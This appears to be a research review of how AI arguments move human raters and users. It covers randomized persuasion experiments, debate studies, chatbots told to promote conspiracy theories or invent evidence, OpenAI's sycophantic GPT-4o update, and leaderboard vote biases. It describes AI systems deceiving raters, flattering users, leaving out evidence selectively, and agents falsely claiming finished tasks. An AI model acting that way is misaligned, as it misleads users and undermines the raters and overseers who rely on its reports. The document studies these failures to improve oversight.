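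An argument can move a rater toward the truth or toward error, either by giving her reasons she can check or by exploiting a weakness in her judgement, such as a habit of deferring to anyone who sounds sure. All four combinations are possible. For example, an AI system might argue that a drug relieves migraine. Whether or not that is true, the system could persuade the rater with reasons she can check or by sounding sure.

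| | The drug works | The drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons the rater can check** | The system cites a real trial in which patients improved | The system cites a real trial in which patients improved by chance, unaware that larger trials found no effect |
| **An exploited weakness** | The system says that no competent doctor doubts it | The system says that no competent doctor doubts it |

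Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a rater was persuaded toward a true or false answer, but not whether the persuasion relied on evidence. If a drug works, a remark about competent doctors that convinces the rater it works counts as an improvement in accuracy, even though the remark provides no evidence.

Definitions of manipulation divide along the same lines. Under an outcome-based definition, an AI system manipulates people if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs or worse decisions. Under a process-based definition, it manipulates them if it works through their weaknesses, whatever the result. Outcomes are easier to measure, but an outcome-based definition would count a doctor as a manipulator for reporting a real trial in good faith and turning out to be wrong. A process-based definition avoids this problem but requires someone to decide what counts as a weakness.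 Deferring to a confident expert, for example, is often sensible, and a rater who never did so would probably make more mistakes.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model, measures both the outcome and the process of manipulation. The outcome measure, efficacy, is how far a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and the process measure, propensity, is how readily it uses manipulative tactics. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not reliably predict efficacy, so researchers need to measure both.

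### Choosing the side at random

An AI system that chooses its own answers will mostly be right on easy questions, where raters would have done well anyway. Comparing raters' accuracy when the system is right and when it is wrong therefore mixes the effect of its arguments with the difficulty of the questions. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning the system to argue for the true or the false answer to each question. They also need a group of raters who answer without AI as a baseline.

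In an invented example, raters choose between two answers and get 60% right unaided. They get 80% right when an AI system argues for the true answer and 35% when it argues for the false one. If the system is right a share r of the time, their average accuracy is

r × 80% + (1 − r) × 35%.

| Invented figures: how often the system is right | Raters' average accuracy | Change from 60% unaided |
|---|---|---|
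| 100% | 80% | +20 points |
| 90% | 75.5% | +15.5 points |
| 70% | 66.5% | +6.5 points |
| 56% | 60% | none |
| 50% | 57.5% | −2.5 points |

If a system is right 90% of the time, its arguments would raise raters' overall accuracy by 15.5 points, even though they lower accuracy by 25 points on the questions the system gets wrong. A company that saw only the overall gain might conclude that the arguments make people better judges. Raters would do better without the system if it were right less than about 56% of the time (25/45).

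For anyone who employs raters to catch a system's mistakes, the raters' 35% accuracy when the system is wrong matters more than their 75.5% overall accuracy. The 75.5% figure assumes that raters respond to a system that is usually right just as they respond to one that is right half the time, but they would presumably learn to trust it more. That could raise their overall accuracy while they caught fewer errors. A rater who always agreed with a system that is right 90% of the time would get 90% of the answers right and approve all of its errors.

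### A quiz with an unreliable partner

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,242 people. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, some chatted by text with one of 354 human persuaders, and others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned persuaders to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

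They ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The last column of the table shows how often each persuader would have to be right to leave average accuracy unchanged, calculated as in the invented example.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Break-even point |
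|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than the paid human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for the wrong one. Its harm (15.1 points) was larger than its help (12.2 points), but this doesn't necessarily mean that people are easier to mislead than to inform, because quiz takers had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. Working alone, they got 29.8% of the questions wrong, and Claude's help removed about 41% of those errors. Its deception removed about 22% of the 70.2% they got right. By this measure, Claude was about twice as effective when it argued for the truth. These are net figures, so they don't show how many people moved in the opposite direction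 to the one Claude argued for.

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, but they would have been wrong about 30% of the time anyway, so Claude's arguments added about 15 percentage points. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. With two options, following truthful advice is the same as answering correctly, yet the paper reports 88.6% for the first and 82.4% for the second. Small differences between persuaders therefore deserve some caution.

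Claude's success at promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question over the ten questions, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% afterwards. Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders, which makes it less likely that these quiz takers were unusually stubborn. They seem to have learned to give Claude's advice less weight after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. However, Claude argued for the wrong answer on half of the questions, and people would have far fewer chances to learn this from a system that is wrong one time in ten.

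### One adviser or two debaters

Earlier researchers used the same random assignment to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. In one condition, a single adviser who had read the story argued for one of two answers, chosen at random. In the other, two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers. The adviser and the debaters could show the judge short quotations that the software had verified. Michael and colleagues describe the single adviser as a worst case of RLHF, because a person has to evaluate claims she cannot check from one source, which deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time.

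*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with better AI debaters and 21 human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tried it on people who already held strong beliefs. Its 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it, judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

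| Task | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories | People | 74% | 84% |
| Unseen stories | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Unseen stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |

Debate did better in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4, the oldest AI system, which was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they noticed its clumsy lies and inferred which answer was wrong. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

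In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and a single adviser who was wrong half the time raised accuracy by 18 points. In the quiz, Claude arguing for the wrong answer half the time would have lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to about 69%. The results probably differ because the story judges started with no knowledge, so even a dishonest adviser's verified quotations taught them something about the story, whereas quiz takers already knew some of the answers and could be talked out of them.

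Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when a system becomes better at winning approval. As a simple substitute for training on approval, they had each model write several versions of an argument, sometimes 16 or more, and used another model to pick the most persuasive. As single advisers became more persuasive, the accuracy of the judges, which were also language models, fell, and advisers arguing for the wrong answer gained the most. As debaters became more persuasive, accuracy rose, because the stronger debaters gained more when they had the right answer. The researchers tentatively suggest that RLHF had already made the advisers good at arguing for correct answers, so searching for persuasive arguments improved their arguments for wrong answers more.

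In 74% of the human judges' wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal the quotation that would have settled the question. The adviser had often quoted the story accurately but left out the part that mattered, which an opposing debater would have a reason to supply.

In the COVID-19 study, the averages for the single adviser conceal a large effect. Accuracy hardly changed overall, going from 61.4% before the conversation to 60.0% after it. But Rahman and colleagues also break their results down by the adviser's side, and combining those figures gives a very different picture:

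| Single adviser on COVID-19 claims | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the right verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Argued for the wrong verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |

These are close to the invented figures of 60%, 80% and 35%. Here too, correct advice was somewhat more persuasive. When the adviser was right and the judge initially wrong, 74.7% of judges switched to the right verdict. When the adviser was wrong and the judge initially right, 50.7% switched to the wrong one. The single adviser lowered accuracy by about 7 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 among sceptical judges, so these effects also partly cancelled out.

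By the figures above, debate would give judges higher average accuracy than a single AI adviser only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would average about 79%, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. However, debate would protect judges much better against the AI system's errors. On questions the adviser gets wrong, judges would be right about 70% of the time with debate and 37% of the time with the adviser.

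### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

When quiz takers already know most of the answers, persuasion can lower their accuracy more than it can raise it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, mostly removed that imbalance by having people discuss claims they were unsure about. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they found neither clearly true nor clearly false and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so stronger belief was nearly always less accurate.

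| Chatbot | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

With no restriction on accuracy, the chatbot moved people about equally far toward and away from their theory, but large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something else.

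People also gave the misleading chatbot better ratings in the first two experiments. In the first, they scored its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and said that it gave them more new information. Training on these ratings would have rewarded the chatbot that misled people. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the chatbot did as instructed, the one arguing against the theory was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher. The later experiments must have favoured that chatbot, so ratings did not reliably favour either side.

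Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds without much affecting its ability to correct people. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory as it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's effect, although only 5.9% of its claims were false. It therefore misled people mostly by selecting true statements that suggested a false conclusion. A fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time will miss this, but can catch it by checking the conclusion against an answer key.

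In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four leading models from different companies permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to argue for it. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims changed people's minds the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but making more false claims did not always make a model more persuasive.

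The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Conversations against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour of it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. People may apply a stricter standard to claims they would repeat in public. If so, asking raters whether they would publicly endorse an answer might lead them to approve fewer wrong ones, which researchers could easily test.

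### More claims, less accuracy

Many persuasion studies deal with political opinions, where researchers can check only the factual claims an AI system makes while arguing. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

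One of the training methods closely resembles training on approval. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. For every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. With open models, this increased opinion change by 2.3 percentage points. It also slightly increased the number of factual claims per conversation.

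The number of claims seems to matter a great deal. Of the eight styles of argument the researchers tried, providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When instructed to provide facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight styles, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.76, but with so few styles the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. One possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model runs out of strong, well-known facts and fills the rest of the conversation with doubtful ones.

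The study shows that participants reached their new opinions partly through false claims. It can't show that their knowledge became less accurate, because they rated their agreement with political statements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found more evidence that volume gives AI its advantage, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. On policy questions, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, though the debaters had researched the issues beforehand and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching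 fell from 4.1 points to zero.

Persuading raters with a large number of claims is hard to classify as giving reasons or as exploiting a weakness. Each true claim is a reason, but nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat, at about one every 20 seconds. Slowing the system down reduces both the pressure and the information, so this experiment can't separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by giving raters all 25 claims in writing, with unlimited time and access to the sources. If raters who can check the claims still accept the argument, its persuasiveness did not depend on overwhelming them.

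### Advocates who did not choose their side

A system in everyday use normally argues for the answer it reached, not one a researcher assigned to it, so the experiments could be misleading in either direction.

An advocate assigned to argue for a falsehood may do it badly. People could tell from GPT-4's lies that it was being deceptive, Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. A system that has made an honest mistake has no such reluctance. It also tends to make mistakes on questions where the wrong answer looks right, and that answer may look right to raters too. Random assignment spreads wrong answers over easy and hard questions alike, though Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues partly corrected for this by using each question's most tempting wrong answer. Raters in these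 experiments usually knew the advice might be wrong, whereas users of a popular chatbot may not be wary.

However, Costello and colleagues told their chatbots to make the strongest possible case and, in three of the experiments, allowed them to invent evidence. Few deployed systems have such instructions, and a system that merely makes a mistake might present it less forcefully.

Random assignment is still the best way to measure an argument's effect on raters while holding the question fixed, but it does not estimate how often a particular system will mislead its users. To estimate that, researchers could collect questions that the system gets wrong without being told to. One group of raters would see the system's own argument, a second would see an argument for the same wrong answer from a copy told to defend it, and a third would answer alone. If raters accepted the system's own errors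 more often than the assigned ones, experiments with assigned advocates would understate the danger.

### Testing how an argument works

Researchers can use accuracy to determine whether an argument led a rater to a true or false answer. To find out how the argument persuaded the rater, they can test whether its effect depends on things the rater does not know.

Checking claims is the simplest way to start, but it doesn't detect selective use of the truth. A better test is to show raters the strongest evidence that the AI system left out. In the story experiments, this would be the quotation that the dishonest adviser withheld. If raters then change their verdict, the argument depended on the omission.

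Researchers can also disclose how the AI system came to argue as it did. Costello and colleagues came close to doing this. After each conversation in favour of a conspiracy theory, they told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. In the fourth, they also gave a correcting conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, and those people's new doubts survived, so only the influence toward truth lasted. But the rebuttal was itself an argument and did more than undo the original effect, so these results don't show how much disclosure alone would have done.

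A cleaner study would tell raters only that the AI system's side had been assigned at random. The figures below continue the earlier invented example.

| Invented share of raters who approve the answer | Answer is true | Answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 40% |
| After the AI system's argument | 80% | 65% |
| After learning that its side was assigned | 75% | 45% |

After disclosure, 15 of the 20 points gained remain for true answers, but only 5 of 25 remain for false answers. A rater has reason to give less weight to the word of an adviser who would have argued for either side, but no reason to discount a quotation she has checked. The remaining effect is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the original effect rested on reasons. A true but selectively chosen quotation would also keep its effect, so researchers should also test the effect of omitted evidence.

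The wording of an argument provides weaker clues. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did. In their statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of the roughly 8-point gap between Claude and the humans in how often quiz takers followed the advice. Such words contain no information about the answer, so their effect could be a sign that Claude's arguments exploited a weakness in the quiz takers' judgment. The researchers warn that the words may also reflect some other feature of Claude's style that they did not measure.

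How a rater is persuaded may matter even when she ends up with the right answer. If a confident tone persuades her of something true, she may get into the habit of trusting that tone and later be persuaded of something false. Costello and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. In their first experiment, people trusted AI more after the conversation, whether the chatbot had argued against their theory (up 0.37 on a seven-point scale) or for it (up 0.52). People who had trusted AI more from the start also moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. This finding compares different people, so it does not establish that raising someone's trust makes her easier to mislead.

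Researchers could test whether tricks used to argue for true answers make raters easier to mislead later. One group of raters would read ten arguments for true answers that rely on checkable evidence, and another would read ten that rely on confidence and appeals to authority. Both groups would then read the same persuasive argument for a false answer. If the second group approved the false answer more often, the earlier tricks would have made its raters less accurate, an effect that a study of only the first ten answers could not detect.

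## User ratings of deployed systems

Users form habits of trust over months of ordinary use, longer than any of the persuasion experiments lasted. Companies that run chatbots collect ratings during that use, mostly as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Users ask their own questions and may have a job or a marriage at stake, so their ratings avoid the artificial setting of a paid quiz. But these ratings are much harder to compare with ground truth.

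Much of what people ask AI systems has no ground truth to compare their ratings with. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations that users had rated and found factual claims in only 12 responses. The rest mostly dealt with recommendations, emotional questions, or general questions about politics and morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

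Users also choose which chatbot to use and what to ask it, so a difference in ratings between two chatbots may come from differences in their users or the questions asked. A developer can avoid this with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new version and others the current one. An A/B test can show which version users prefer, but not which is more accurate.

A third problem is that most ratings are voluntary. If 80% of users are satisfied with each of two kinds of conversation, but satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating after a personal one, the personal kind could get a higher share of positive ratings.

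| Invented figures, 1,000 conversations of each kind | Practical questions | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users, and share who click | 800, of whom 2% | 800, of whom 6% |
| Dissatisfied users, and share who click | 200, of whom 10% | 200, of whom 10% |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 16 of 36 (44%) | 48 of 68 (71%) |

The gap of 27 points comes entirely from who clicked.

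### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company withdrew within days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

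The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
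| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| A dedicated test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the impressions of a few experts, and it released the update because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. It said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block future releases, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

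*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An A/B test that ends after a few days would have the same weakness.

The case shows that real users can prefer a version that its own developer soon judges to be worse. It doesn't show that users' beliefs became less accurate, because OpenAI did not report measuring that. The company judged the update against its own principles for how the model should behave, which are independent of users' ratings but are not ground truth. It also published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much more users liked the new version.

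The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The explanation is plausible because experiments with simulated users have shown that training on such data can teach a chatbot to please people in ways that harm them, but the same update included several other changes that could have contributed.

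User feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after release, so it may have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it. The scale of the release may partly explain this. According to OpenAI, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If an update seriously misled one user in a thousand, it would mislead about ten people in a trial of 10,000 and half a million after a full release.

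### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

The GPT-4o case involves a single update and was described without numbers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings on a much larger scale. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a single transcript whether the harm occurred.

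They first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three kinds of potential. Severe potential for distortion of reality, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

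Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human label. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. The researchers acknowledge that the rates are not precise.

To study approval, they applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations. They also looked for signs in the transcripts that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had written.

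| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Thumbs-up share, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share, signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user hands her moral judgements over to Claude | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make many of her decisions | Above average | Well below average |

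Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings in every subject area, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the pattern. But satisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating after personal conversations, as in the invented example. Users may also have had good reason to be pleased. If someone asks for help with a difficult message and likes the result, the conversation counts as having potential for distorted action, even if the message says exactly what she means.

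The last column resembles the experiment with revealed outcomes, in which shoppers lowered their ratings after learning that a product had failed, but it is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues often identified harm from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets following Claude's advice will probably not click thumbs-up. Part of the fall in ratings therefore comes from how the conversations were selected. The method also leaves out users who regretted following the advice but never returned to say so, and it doesn't compare those with regrets to people who followed similar advice and were glad.

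The result for distortion of reality doesn't have this problem, and it may be the most important one in the study. In these cases the user had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users still held the belief, so they continued to approve. However, the ground truth here is Claude Opus 4.5's judgement, based only on what it read. The model can recognise that a claim about aliens sending messages is false, but it can't check whether a user's colleague really is plotting against her.

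In a better test, researchers would contact a random sample of users a few weeks after they received advice, whether or not they had rated it, and ask what they did and how it turned out. For some kinds of advice, such as how to fill in a tax form, the researchers could also check the outcome against documents.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour such replies. They invented 360 conversations designed to provoke them and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest did not change the share of harmful replies much, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them. Because the conversations were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

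### Votes against correct answers

Public leaderboards release more of their data than chatbot companies do. On Arena, visitors compare two models' replies and can vote for one, call a tie, or reject both. They see the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, compared such votes with correct answers. They selected 2,773 mathematical questions with a definite answer from 135,634 votes cast between April and July 2025. Two language models judged whether each reply was correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 questions on which the models agreed.

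| Replies to the same question | Share of questions | How visitors voted |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | 23% | Chose the correct reply 74% of the time |
| Both correct | 67% | Chose a winner anyway 56% of the time |

The remaining 10% or so must be questions that both models got wrong, where a vote for either model rewards a wrong answer. The 74% is well above chance, but visitors could check these problems with a calculator or another source. They erred mostly on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as discounts and taxes. The answer key is imperfect because two language models can make the same mistake.

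When both replies were correct, style probably decided many votes, though no one style dominated. A language model described half of the winning replies as concise and 48% as elaborate. Some votes seem to have been arbitrary, since visitors chose a winner in 79% of the cases where the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there".

### Length, bold type and citations

*RSI Arena* (2026) collected people's votes on ten models, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Models' ratings correlated at 0.73 with their progress on standard tests and at 0.78 with the typical length of their answers. With only ten models, these figures can't show whether people were rewarding ability or length, because the more capable models may have written more.

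Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed far more data, 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They estimated how much several features of an answer raised its odds of winning, holding the other features and the model's identity constant. An answer had 11% higher odds if it had one standard deviation more bold type than its rival, 8% higher if it was longer by the same measure, and 17% higher if its vocabulary was more varied. These effects are small for a single vote, since between two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%.

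Small effects can still change a ranking when models consistently write in different styles. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, the live site's own adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth by comparing it with tests that don't involve votes. For 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The formatting adjustment did not bring the ranking closer to any of the seven tests they used, although the differences were within the margin of error. One explanation is that clear structure and completeness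 are part of what makes an answer good, so adjusting for them also removes information about quality. To separate this from a bias toward appearance, researchers would have to change an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

The evidence on citations comes closer to showing that appearance misleads raters. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Citations that supported the claim were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), and so were citations to irrelevant pages (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. An irrelevant page gives no reason to believe a claim, so people who reward such citations are probably relying on the appearance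 of evidence. These are correlations, though, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that when people compared answers to research questions, more citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 6.5 percentage points. A mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points, while citing a wider variety of sources raised it by 11.7 points. Raters can see a mismatched list on the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

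Detailed instructions may also reduce raters' bias toward longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and they preferred the longer answer only 51% of the time. But the answers were short role-plays with a median length difference of three tokens, so there was little difference in length for annotators to reward.

### Private tests and rising standards

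Developers can also raise their scores without improving the models. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. Even if ten versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its real level. Given the correlation of 0.72 with test results on the French site, *Why machines will still not rule the world* goes too far in concluding that these leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Still, a ranking can track ability across models while many individual votes go to wrong answers.

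Ratings from different periods are also hard to compare because raters can become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. New voters don't explain all of the increase, because the share also rose among voters tracked over time by an identifier based on their internet address.

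In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. That share would probably have grown if voters had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, so most of the change seems to be that they became stricter. This is calibration drift in the opposite direction from what a persuasive system would cause. A developer comparing thumbs-up rates from January and June could mistake it for a decline in the product, or could fail to notice that a chatbot was getting better at flattery because its users were also becoming harder to please.

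Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference for each month, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Much like anchor answers in a study of paid raters, unchanged models show how strict voters have become, but not how accurate they are.

### What a developer could publish

Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor the Anthropic study compares users' ratings with verified results. OpenAI gave no rates, and Sharma and colleagues compared ratings with a language model's assessment of the transcript. Outside researchers may be able to go further, because Anthropic has let three research institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data through a tool that protects users' privacy.

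User ratings would be easiest to compare with ground truth for AI agents, which carry out tasks and then report that they have finished. Auditors can check whether an agent booked the flight or fixed the program. A developer could add such an audit to an ordinary A/B test.

| Invented A/B test | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 70% | 76% |
| Tasks the agent says it finished | 90% | 94% |
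| Tasks it did finish, according to auditors | 82% | 80% |
| False claims of having finished | 8% | 14% |

If auditors checked 400 tasks for each version, the 2-point fall in finished tasks would be within the margin of error, but the 6-point rise in false claims would be more than 2.5 standard errors. The auditors would need to draw tasks from all conversations, because users who never noticed a failure may not have left a rating. The developer could then report the false approval rate, which is how often users who left a rating gave a thumbs-up to work that was not done.

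### Paid raters, voters and users

Chandna and colleagues' doubts about ordinary RLHF concern paid raters, not users. Leaderboard visitors are a third group, and each group can make different mistakes.

| | Paid raters | Leaderboard visitors | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose question it is | Usually someone else's | Their own, often to test the models | Their own, often because they need the answer |
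| What they judge | Often two answers, with instructions | Two anonymous answers | Usually one answer |
| Who gives ratings | Everyone hired to | Those who choose to | Those who choose to |
| What the system knows about them | Usually nothing | Little beyond the conversation | Possibly a memory of past conversations |

Users know what they meant to ask, while paid raters have to guess. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, three expert annotators agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing (a kappa of 0.36). Some of the disagreement may come from users' mistakes, and some from experts misreading what the user wanted.

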